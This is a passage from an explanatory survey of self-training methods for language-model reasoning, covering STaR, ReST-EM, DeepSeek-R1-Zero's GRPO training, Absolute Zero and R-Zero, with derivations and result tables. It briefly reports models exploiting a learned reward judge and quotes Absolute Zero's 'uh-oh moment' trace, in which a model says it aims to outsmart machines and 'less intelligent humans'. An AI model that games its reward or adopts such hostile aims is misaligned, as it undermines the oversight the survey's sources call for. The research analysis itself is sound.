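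STaR's filter checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. This matters most for multiple-choice questions, where a guess among five options is right 20% of the time. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer on half its attempts and guesses on the other half. The filter then keeps 60% of the attempts, and one in six of those contains worthless reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that a higher sampling temperature, which makes the model's outputs more varied, led to more right answers with wrong reasoning. In the addition task, the written steps became meaningless and learning stalled.

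At the ordinary low temperature, the model's reasoning traces stayed readable. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR training. They were 30% more likely to rank the explanation from after training above the one from before, and 74% more likely to rank it above a human-written one. Zelikman and colleagues took the second result as a sign of how hard it is to collect good explanations from people. On GSM8K, the model used the same number of calculation steps as the human solution in 53% to 57% of cases.

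### Doubts about showing the answer

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) later tried rationalization in preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*. They saw a substantial increase in solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning, and left rationalization out of their method.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) give a stronger warning in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They took a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length and fine-tuned it on 800 of its own correct responses. Its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell slightly, from 54.79% to 51.04%. When they repeated the training with 800 correct responses that the model had written while it could see a full solution, accuracy fell to 20.21%.

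Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to missing expressions of doubt. In a separate comparison on 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per response when working alone, but 9 times when it could see the solution. Training on responses written with the solution visible teaches the model a confident style that depends on information it won't have later.

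The experiment does not replicate STaR exactly, because Zelikman and colleagues showed the model only the answer. When Kim and colleagues showed the model the final write-up without the reasoning behind it, the responses stayed almost as long as unaided ones and kept most of the words expressing uncertainty. Showing only the answer would therefore probably do less harm. The result still casts some doubt on Pope's premise that people can read the training texts and see where a round will move the model, because all 800 responses had the right answer and the problem was something missing from them.

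### Voting instead of an answer key

STaR requires the correct answers to its training questions. Huang and colleagues used a majority vote instead. They had Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM attempt each question 32 times, then fine-tuned it on every trace that reached the most common answer. The vote is a usable verifier only if the most common answers tend to be correct, and on GSM8K, answers with more agreement were more accurate.

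Single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. Before training, a vote over many attempts had already scored 74.4%, so much of the gain may come from the model learning to reach in one attempt the answers it could already reach by voting. But voting accuracy also rose, to 82.1%, as did accuracy on six sets of questions from outside the training data. Huang and colleagues ran only one round, so their results don't show how long such gains last.

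### ReST-EM and the flattening of gains

Singh and colleagues studied several rounds at larger scale. Their method, ReST-EM, works like STaR without rationalization, but samples many attempts per problem. They applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models, using competition mathematics problems from MATH and introductory programming tasks from APPS. In each round, they sampled 32 attempts per mathematics problem or 64 per programming task, kept at most 10 correct ones for each, and fine-tuned the base model on them.

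On MATH, the larger PaLM 2 model made most of its progress in the first round. It reached 41% after the second and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the first round also brought most of the gain, but the second lowered test accuracy while accuracy on the training problems rose steadily. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

They also tested whether repeated rounds work better than one larger round. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.9% for three ordinary rounds. The 1.6-point difference favours repetition, but the researchers lacked the resources to rerun their experiments to measure chance variation.

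Another comparison used about 5,000 MATH questions with one solution each. Training on the model's own solutions gave better results than training on human-written ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model's solutions are closer to what it already tends to write. If so, at least the first rounds of self-training may change how a model writes less than training on human demonstrations does.

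### What a perfect filter does

A short derivation explains why gains should flatten. In Singh and colleagues' analysis, the target for each round is the model's current distribution with every trace weighted by its reward. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the model writes trace $y$ for one particular problem, and let $r(y)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A model that imitates the filtered traces perfectly then has the distribution

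$$\pi_1(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,r(y)}{Z_0}, \qquad Z_0 = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,r(y).$$

The number $Z_0$ is the model's accuracy on the problem. The probability of each wrong trace drops to zero, and the probability of each correct trace is divided by $Z_0$. In the baker's problem the accuracy was 25%, so every correct trace becomes four times as likely. The probability of a textbook solution rises from 4% to 16%, and that of an odd but correct one rises from 1% to 4%, so the textbook solution remains four times as likely as the odd one.

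A second round on the same problem changes nothing. Every trace is now correct, so $Z_1 = 1$ and $\pi_2 = \pi_1$. The earlier formula for repeated selection, $\pi_n \propto \pi_0 c^n$, gives the same result, because an exact answer key accepts a given trace either always or never. This means $c$ is 1 or 0, so $c^n = c$ for every $n \geq 1$.

In practice, the model only partly learns to imitate its correct answers, and a limited sample can miss rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 32 attempts will all fail about 72% of the time. Later rounds partly make up for both problems, but longer training or more samples in the first round could do the same.

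Any further gain has to come from generalisation. Training on solved problems helps the model solve problems it had failed, and the new solutions then become training texts. In STaR's addition task, for example, learning short sums helped the model learn longer ones. By the same reasoning, improvement levels off when solving some problems no longer helps with the rest.

### Self-training since 2025

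The experiments with STaR, majority voting and ReST-EM date from 2022 and 2023 and used models far weaker than current ones. The basic method is still used, with many changes to how answers are filtered.

*Semantic Voting* (2025) describes two successors to the majority vote of Huang and colleagues. ScPO trains a model to prefer its most common answer to its least common one, and TTRL uses the vote as the reward in reinforcement learning. This kind of voting requires answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. *Better, Faster* (2026) compared training on votes with training on true answers for several Qwen2.5 models. Training on votes gave slightly worse results, but still an average gain of 6.14%.

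A model can also judge its own solutions. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a solution enters the training set only if it passes three checks by the same model, including one for factuality and one for correctness, by unanimous vote. Qwen3 models of several sizes improved on mathematics, science and programming questions they had not trained on. More sampling and stricter checking both helped.

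Gains do not always flatten quickly. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports a programming loop in which each round's gain added to the last. A filter ran each program and accepted it only if it passed a strict test. This filter produced better results with 8 attempts per task than a looser one did with 32. The paper attributes the difference to the filter's precision, which is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Over a wide range, gains on new tasks rose in proportion to the number of correct programs in the training set.

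Self-distillation with privileged information extends the idea behind rationalization. A copy of the model is given a correct solution or an error message, and the model is trained to match the copy's predictions token by token. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined one such method, SDPO, whose reported programming gains had been measured on its training problems. They split the problems in half and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one half. Its accuracy on that half rose by 23.1 points on the tests used in training. On the other half, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points, while reinforcement learning with the same tests raised it by 3.7. Large gains on training problems are therefore poor evidence that a self-training loop will keep improving.

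One variant does not filter for correctness. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty or one-line responses, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a set of test problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

A model that learned to imitate its own ordinary, unfiltered samples perfectly would not change. Zhang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature and cut off unlikely tokens, so the model trained on a reshaped version of its own distribution. They argue that this removes distracting options where only one token makes sense, while preserving variety where several approaches could work. Changing the original model's temperature at test time moved its accuracy only between 41.3% and 43.5%, so training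 had an effect that this adjustment could not produce.

The cut-off would also tend to remove very rare usages, because a token outside the permitted set never appears in the training texts. But a high temperature makes unusual words that survive the cut more common.

### Which correct traces become more common

Perfect filtering preserves the odds between two correct traces for the same problem. A KL penalty does too. The objective is again the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference model, and Adhinarta and colleagues give the distribution that maximises it:

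$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing this expression for trace $a$ by the one for trace $b$ removes the constant $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

If both traces earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their odds are the same as in the reference model. $\beta$ therefore only affects the balance between correct and incorrect traces. In the baker's problem, where the reference model is right 25% of the time, a $\beta$ of 1 gives an accuracy of about 48%, and a $\beta$ of 0.05 gives almost 100%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches perfect filtering.

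The guarantee no longer holds at exactly zero, because any distribution that contains only correct traces gets the maximum score of 1. The model's starting point, the size of its updates and the traces that happened to come up early determine which of these distributions training produces.

These results compare traces for a single problem. A style of writing can also spread across problems, and a style that more often leads to correct answers will then become more common. In an invented example, 10% of a model's traces are in an odd style that succeeds 75% of the time, and the rest are in a plain style that succeeds 50% of the time. If the odd style carries over to new problems, and if imitation is perfect and both success rates stay fixed, as in the earlier calculation about an odd phrase, each round multiplies the odds that a trace is in the odd style by $0.75/0.50 = 1.5$.

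| Rounds | Share of traces in the odd style | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 14% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 46% | 61.4% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 71.6% |

On a single problem, the style's share would rise to 14% and stop, because every remaining trace would be correct. In this example it keeps growing because each round brings new failures to filter out. Generalisation makes further improvement possible, but it also lets the style spread. The whole gain in accuracy here comes from the change of style, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would see steady progress.

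The same process can also remove odd habits. If the odd style succeeded only 40% of the time, its share would fall to about 1% after ten rounds.

A KL penalty against a fixed reference model limits the style's spread but may not prevent it. With the same success rates, the best trade-off between success and the penalty multiplies the style's original odds by $e^{0.25/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. The style's final share is about 23% when $\beta$ is 0.25 and 94% when it is 0.05. If developers replace the reference with the newest model after every round, the style's share starts growing again each time.

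STaR and ReST-EM fine-tune the base model afresh in each round, which also limits how far the trained model drifts from it. Singh and colleagues chose this approach partly for that reason, and it helped their models on programming tasks outside the training set. Some drift remains, since the training texts still come from the latest model.

Zelikman and colleagues found that when they left the worked examples out of STaR's prompt during sampling, later traces became less and less like those examples. Keeping the examples in greatly reduced this drift. The new style was not necessarily better. In a related comparison on CommonsenseQA, leaving the examples out of fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 60.9%. Wording can evidently drift even when the change isn't rewarded, and a few human-written examples in the prompt may be enough to prevent much of it.

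## Reinforcement learning from a bare base model

The worked examples in STaR's prompt gave the model a style to follow. In January 2025, DeepSeek announced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason at length without any such examples, and described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which differs from the January paper on several points that matter for legibility.

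DeepSeek left out supervised fine-tuning because Guo and colleagues suspected that imitating people limits a model's performance and keeps it from finding better, non-humanlike ways of reasoning. The experiment therefore tests part of Pope's argument. The model started from human text, but very little in its later training favoured human ways of reasoning.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Its 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text came from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English.

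DeepSeek put every question into the same short template. The template describes an assistant that first thinks "in the mind" and then answers, with separate tags around the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek deliberately left out advice on strategy, such as to check the result.

The model earned an outcome reward for accuracy and an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between the tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge, because it had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's flaws during large-scale training.

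In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million answers.

### Group relative policy optimisation

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of an older method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. That is hard for long reasoning traces, because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO drops the second network and scores each answer against others to the same question, as in the first example with the baker's problem. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the score of answer $i$, called its advantage, is

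$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The table shows four invented answers to the baker's problem. Each answer can earn 1 point for accuracy and 1 for format. The rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71.

| Final answer | Tags in place | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 (correct) | Yes | 2 | +1.41 |
| 54 (correct) | No | 1 | 0 |
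| 19 (wrong) | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 19 (wrong) | No | 0 | −1.41 |

Early in training, the format reward can matter as much as the final answer. Once every response has the required tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out, so only the final answers matter.

If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) examined tasks that a base model never solved. Several standard methods made no progress on them, but mixing in easier problems got training started. Reinforcement learning from a base model therefore needs some problems that the model already solves some of the time.

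GRPO then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so the model had changed somewhat by the later updates. Clipping the ratio removes the incentive to push any answer's probability too far at once. The last term is the KL penalty.

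### Higher scores and longer traces

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Human competitors average about 38%. The January version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0%, but both versions report 86.7% when the model's answer is chosen by majority vote over several answers.

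The traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Both versions describe this growth as the model's own development, without outside adjustment. But the *Nature* version also reports that DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and that accuracy and length both jumped at that point. At least that part of the growth followed a decision by the developers.

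Longer traces don't always mean more useful reasoning, either. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified a bias in GRPO that can make incorrect answers progressively longer. This can happen when the calculation divides each answer's contribution by its length, as a common version does. A wrong answer of 8,000 tokens then gets only a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets.

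### The "aha moment"

The best-known passage from R1-Zero comes from an intermediate version of the model, which was asked for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. It squared both sides twice, reached an awkward fourth-degree equation and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started the problem again.

The January paper presented this as the model learning to spend more time on a problem by re-evaluating its first approach. The *Nature* version links the aha moment to a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait". In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo and colleagues report that the word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. They also counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "mistake",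 "verify" and "but", and found that the total rose five- to sevenfold.

These counts support a modest version of the claim. R1-Zero came to write in a way that looks like a person checking their work, and DeepSeek had not shown it examples of this during reinforcement learning. But longer traces tend to contain more of any word, and "wait" spiked at about the time DeepSeek raised the length limit. The famous passage also shows a change of tone more clearly than a change of method. After the exclamation, the model repeats the earlier step of squaring both sides, and the published excerpt ends before any new idea appears. Researchers disagree about whether such habits came from the training or were already in the base model.

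### Mixed languages and poor formatting

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read. Guo and colleagues report that the model occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one trace. It also tended to omit the formatting that helps a reader find the answer, and after the reasoning it wrote only the final result. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its response, it scored 46.6%, compared with 58.6% for its base model.

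Guo and colleagues suggest that the model mixed languages because its pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English. That would explain which languages appeared, but not why the model switched between them within a trace.

The KL penalty offered little protection. DeepSeek set its weight, $\beta$, to 0.001, which reduces the penalty in the earlier example of a very rare phrase from 0.41 to about 0.008, compared with advantages of around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the newest version every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer counted any drift before that point.

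### The repair in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, the model the company intended people to use, went through four further stages. The first three produced intermediate models called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

1. Readable starting traces. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's answers to thousands of questions and kept those that were correct and readable, using filters for repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style. A language model rewrote more of them in the same style, translating each into the language of its question, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on this set to make Dev1.
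2. Reinforcement learning with a language-consistency reward. This reward is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. The result was Dev2.
3. Filtered self-training. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, removing those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 samples of writing and other tasks and fine-tuned the base model afresh to make Dev3.
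4. More reinforcement learning, which also used models that scored helpfulness and safety. This produced DeepSeek-R1.

The scores after each stage, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
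| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (instructions about form) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Dev1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but much worse at competition mathematics. The January paper reported only that the starting traces led to better performance than R1-Zero's. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker mathematics to the small size of the starting set. The final model made up the loss on AIME but stayed below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science.

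The remaining gap between Dev1 and R1-Zero may not come from making the traces legible, because the two models were also trained differently. Dev1 was a base model fine-tuned on a few thousand traces, whereas R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison would fine-tune another copy of the base model on the same number of R1-Zero's unedited traces.

The first stage also makes DeepSeek-R1's conversational voice poor evidence that self-taught models stay humanlike by themselves. R1-Zero usually writes "we" or uses no pronoun, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues explain that DeepSeek chose the first person because users find it engaging. They warn that R1's vivid reasoning mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence.

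The procedure resembles cultural transmission more closely than R1-Zero's training did. Human editors had to understand one model's traces well enough to rewrite them, and a new model then learned from the rewritten versions. A trace that no person could follow was unlikely to be kept, but only because DeepSeek added the requirement that traces be readable.

### What the language reward cost

Language mixing returned during the next round of reinforcement learning even though training had started from readable traces, so DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward.

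Even a small difference in the language reward can matter, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose a trace of 200 words in answer to an English question contains 10 Chinese words. Its language reward is 0.95, only 0.05 below the maximum. If four answers are all correct and the other three are entirely in English, the mixed one gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were the only wrong answer of the four. If the mixed answer is the only correct one, it gets +1.73. The language reward therefore works mainly as a tie-breaker, strongly discouraging mixing when the answers are equally accurate but hardly at all when the mixed answers are the correct ones.

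The January paper reported that the reward caused a "slight degradation" in performance and gave no figures. The *Nature* supplement describes the experiment behind this statement. DeepSeek ran it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's data. During training, the share of words in the target language stayed stable with the reward and gradually fell without it. The model trained with the reward performed about the same on mathematics and slightly worse on programming.

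So keeping to one language only slightly reduced one small model's performance, which means that mixing languages can't have contributed much to its mathematics. The loss could be different for a model of R1-Zero's size trained from a bare base. It could also be larger after much longer training, when a model has had more time to find uses for unusual wording.

The reward also measures only one part of legibility. If a trace used "marinade" to mean "subtract", the word would still count as English. A compressed trace with half its grammar missing could also get the full reward, as could a legible but unfaithful one.

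### Other runs from base models

Other groups soon repeated the basic experiment. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. It used PPO and rewarded only correct answers, with no format reward or KL penalty, so nothing in the objective favoured ordinary wording. The models still quickly adopted the template's tags, because the checker looked for the answer between them.

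The largest model beat the one DeepSeek trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base on AIME and two other tests. Hu and colleagues stress that their model needed a tenth as many training steps, but each step used 8,192 answers, compared with 512 in DeepSeek's run, so their run used more answers in total.

Around step 680, reward and response length both rose suddenly. Hu and colleagues read outputs from before and after that point and found more pronounced reflection afterwards. They also tracked five markers of reflection, such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively". These ordinary English words persisted without any KL penalty, which is encouraging, but counting five markers reveals little about the rest of the text.

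Qwen models may be unusually easy to train with reinforcement learning. Zeng, Huang and colleagues found in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) that Qwen2.5 base models could already follow instructions and reflect on their own work. They therefore trained ten base models, including Meta's Llama 3, two Mistral models and one from DeepSeek's mathematics series. The models developed in different ways, so a single family is a poor guide to the rest. The researchers also say they were the first to report an "aha moment" in small models outside the Qwen family.

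*Olmo 3* (2025) addresses the related problem that most open models come without their pretraining data. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models start from a base model whose training text is public. There are separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, and one for a mixture of all four. The developers removed overlaps between the reinforcement-learning problems and the earlier training text. When one of these models develops a strange habit, researchers can check whether it already appeared in that text.

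In the largest of these runs, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026, *Ring-Zero*) trained a base model with a trillion parameters. A straightforward version of the method produced repetitive traces that lacked clear structure. Their full procedure added a step resembling expert iteration. They took the shortest of several correct traces for each problem, had the model delete redundant parts, and fine-tuned the base model on the edited traces before resuming reinforcement learning.

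Tang and colleagues report that the final model developed structured formatting, self-checking and a humanlike tone without human demonstrations. They also describe it as showing "context anxiety". They attribute these behaviours to scale, but selecting and trimming the traces may have helped with readability. They judged comprehensibility by having another language model choose the better of two traces, so their results don't directly show how well people could follow the traces. They also fine-tuned a weaker model on the traces and measured how much it improved, which is closer to the cultural test, though the learner was a model.

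The runs show several kinds of odd text.

| Run | Base model | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Mixed English and Chinese, poor formatting |
| Guo and colleagues, early trials | Models with 7 and 16 billion parameters | Repetition as answers grew longer |
| Guo and colleagues, language-reward test | Distilled Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Growing language mixing without the reward |
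| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Fast adoption of the tags, more words of reflection |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-Math | Patterns that varied by model, with reflection in small non-Qwen models |
| Tang and colleagues | Trillion-parameter model | Poor structure and redundancy before the changes to training |

Language mixing recurs, but the clear cases here are in the DeepSeek and Qwen families, both from Chinese developers. Models from other families may also mix languages. The replications mostly measured accuracy, length and reflection, and a model can do well on all three while mixing languages. Poor structure and repetition appear to be more general problems, and neither requires a bilingual base model.

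### What "without human demonstrations" leaves in place

The "zero" in R1-Zero refers to the absence of worked examples after pretraining. The pretraining text, the problems and the answers all remained.

Guo and colleagues say the pretraining data contained a substantial amount of mathematics and code, which exposed the base model to many reasoning traces and enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add these intentionally. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

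In another experiment, DeepSeek tried to rule out the influence of OpenAI's reasoning models by training Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model released in August 2024, before the first of those models appeared that September. With reinforcement learning alone, it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version trained to follow instructions. Long traces from OpenAI's reasoning models were therefore not necessary for the improvement. The experiment does not rule out the influence of human solutions, which are common in mathematical text on the web.

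The problems also came largely from people. DeepSeek's reasoning set contained 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, along with programming contest problems, real software bugs, science questions and logic puzzles, some of them generated by programs. Each problem had an answer key or a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check them, so the choice of verifier also determined what kind of reasoning the model practised.

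Training on tasks without definite answers tends to involve more human judgement. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) extends the method to such tasks by training a separate model to score responses according to human preferences. This rewards responses that people like to read, but it also reintroduces the kind of exploitable scoring model that DeepSeek avoided.

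## Models that write their own training problems

R1-Zero trained mostly on problems people had written. In a self-generated curriculum, the model writes the problems as well as solving them. The training loop then needs a way to choose useful problems and a way to find their answers.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model acts as both a proposer, which writes programming problems, and a solver, which attempts them. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers.

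### How Absolute Zero makes a problem

Each problem starts from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. A program for the baker's problem could take the number of boxes and the number of rolls sold, and return 12 times the first minus the second. With 7 and 30 as input, the output is 54. Hiding a different part gives three types of task:

- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
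- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. An answer of 5 boxes and 6 rolls is as good as 7 and 30, because Python checks only that the result is 54.
- Induction: the solver sees some input-output pairs and a short description, and writes a program. Python also tests it on pairs that the solver has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes the program and the input, and Python computes the output. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and the description. Python rejects programs that crash, use forbidden modules or give different outputs on two runs. Accepted problems go into a store, and the proposer's prompt includes six of them and an instruction to produce something different. Zhao and colleagues started the process from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

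Every accepted problem therefore has a correct answer, even if the model can't find it.

### The reward for a good problem

To judge a problem's difficulty, the solver attempts it eight times. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of correct attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1,\\ 1-\bar{r} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

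This is called a learnability reward, because it is meant to pay for problems that the solver can learn from.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.875 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 0.125 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 |

The highest reward goes to a problem that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts, although Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty. Proposing such a problem is risky, because the reward is zero if the solver never succeeds. If the solver's true chance of success is $q$, the average reward is $(1-q) - (1-q)^8$, which is highest when $q$ is about 26%. The baker's problem, at 25%, would earn about 0.65 on average, while a problem with a 1% chance of success would earn about 0.07.

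The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format. Badly formatted answers and invalid problems receive −1. Training uses no KL penalty.

### What the training achieved

The table gives averages over programming and mathematics tests, with the two subjects weighted equally. None of the self-written problems came from these tests.

| Base model | Before | After |
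|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

Practice on code also helped with mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model's score on the mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. During the 500-step runs, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps on tests that resembled the training tasks, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving.

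Zhao and colleagues stress that their 7-billion-parameter Coder model beat the best earlier model of its size by 1.8 points. That earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated problems, but it started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, not the Coder version. When Absolute Zero also started from the ordinary model, it scored 46.8, so in that comparison training on self-written problems worked nearly as well as training on human-curated ones.

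### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of the Llama run, the model wrote a trace about designing a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output would be extremely hard to deduce. Its stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and cited it as a reason for continued human oversight.

The prompt makes the trace less mysterious. As the proposer, the model was told to write a program that demands deep reasoning "to deduce the output from the input", which a test subject would then attempt as an "I.Q. test". It was also rewarded for problems that the solver failed most of the time. Much of the trace restates this assignment in a theatrical tone, but the prompt does not explain the remark about less intelligent humans.

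One selected trace can show that a run of this kind can produce such text, but not how common the text is, whether training made it more likely, or whether it affected anything the model did. Zhao and colleagues mention several worrying traces from the Llama model but print only this one and give no rate. A useful follow-up would be to run the same prompt thousands of times on the original Llama model and on later checkpoints, then count the hostile remarks without knowing which model wrote them.

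The trace is also poor evidence of drift away from human language, because a boast about outwitting lesser minds is readable and a familiar kind of human writing. Another trace shows a clearer, though mild, sign of drift. The model switches to Chinese for half a sentence while explaining a program in English. The Chinese clause, about avoiding repeated and reversed pairs, makes sense in context.

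### Majority votes in place of a checker

Most questions do not come with a program that can check the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes two copies of one base model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them, and trains them in turns. The solver answers each new question several times, and the majority answer becomes the label. The challenger gets the highest reward when half of the answers match the label, and is penalized for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The solver then trains on questions where its answers agreed some of the time, but not too often or too rarely, and is rewarded for giving the majority answer.

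Huang and colleagues reported gains of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues ran the method on the same model for longer. In their evaluation, its average on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.17 to a peak of 49.10 in the third round, then fell to 34.60 by the tenth, 11.57 points below where it started.

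The reward explains part of the decline. Absolute Zero measures how often the solver is right, whereas R-Zero measures how often the solver's answers to the same question match. Those answers differ when a question is hard, but also when it has no answer.

*R-Diverse* (2026) uses two questions to illustrate how R-Zero's problems become more challenging. The first-round question is to find the smallest whole number whose square has exactly twice as many divisors as the number itself. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors and twice any whole number is even. The second-round question is to find the smallest perfect cube whose digits multiply to a perfect square, and the answer is 1.

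Li and colleagues measured the problem by having GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judge 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter lowered the share further, to 27.64% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round. This implies that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass.

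Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions do harm by training the base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The original version contained 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol repaired in the second version. The model averaged 49.91 after training on the repaired set, compared with 46.54 after training on the original. The repairs relied on a much stronger model, but the result supports the claim that bad questions are one cause of the decline.

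### Many versions of the same question

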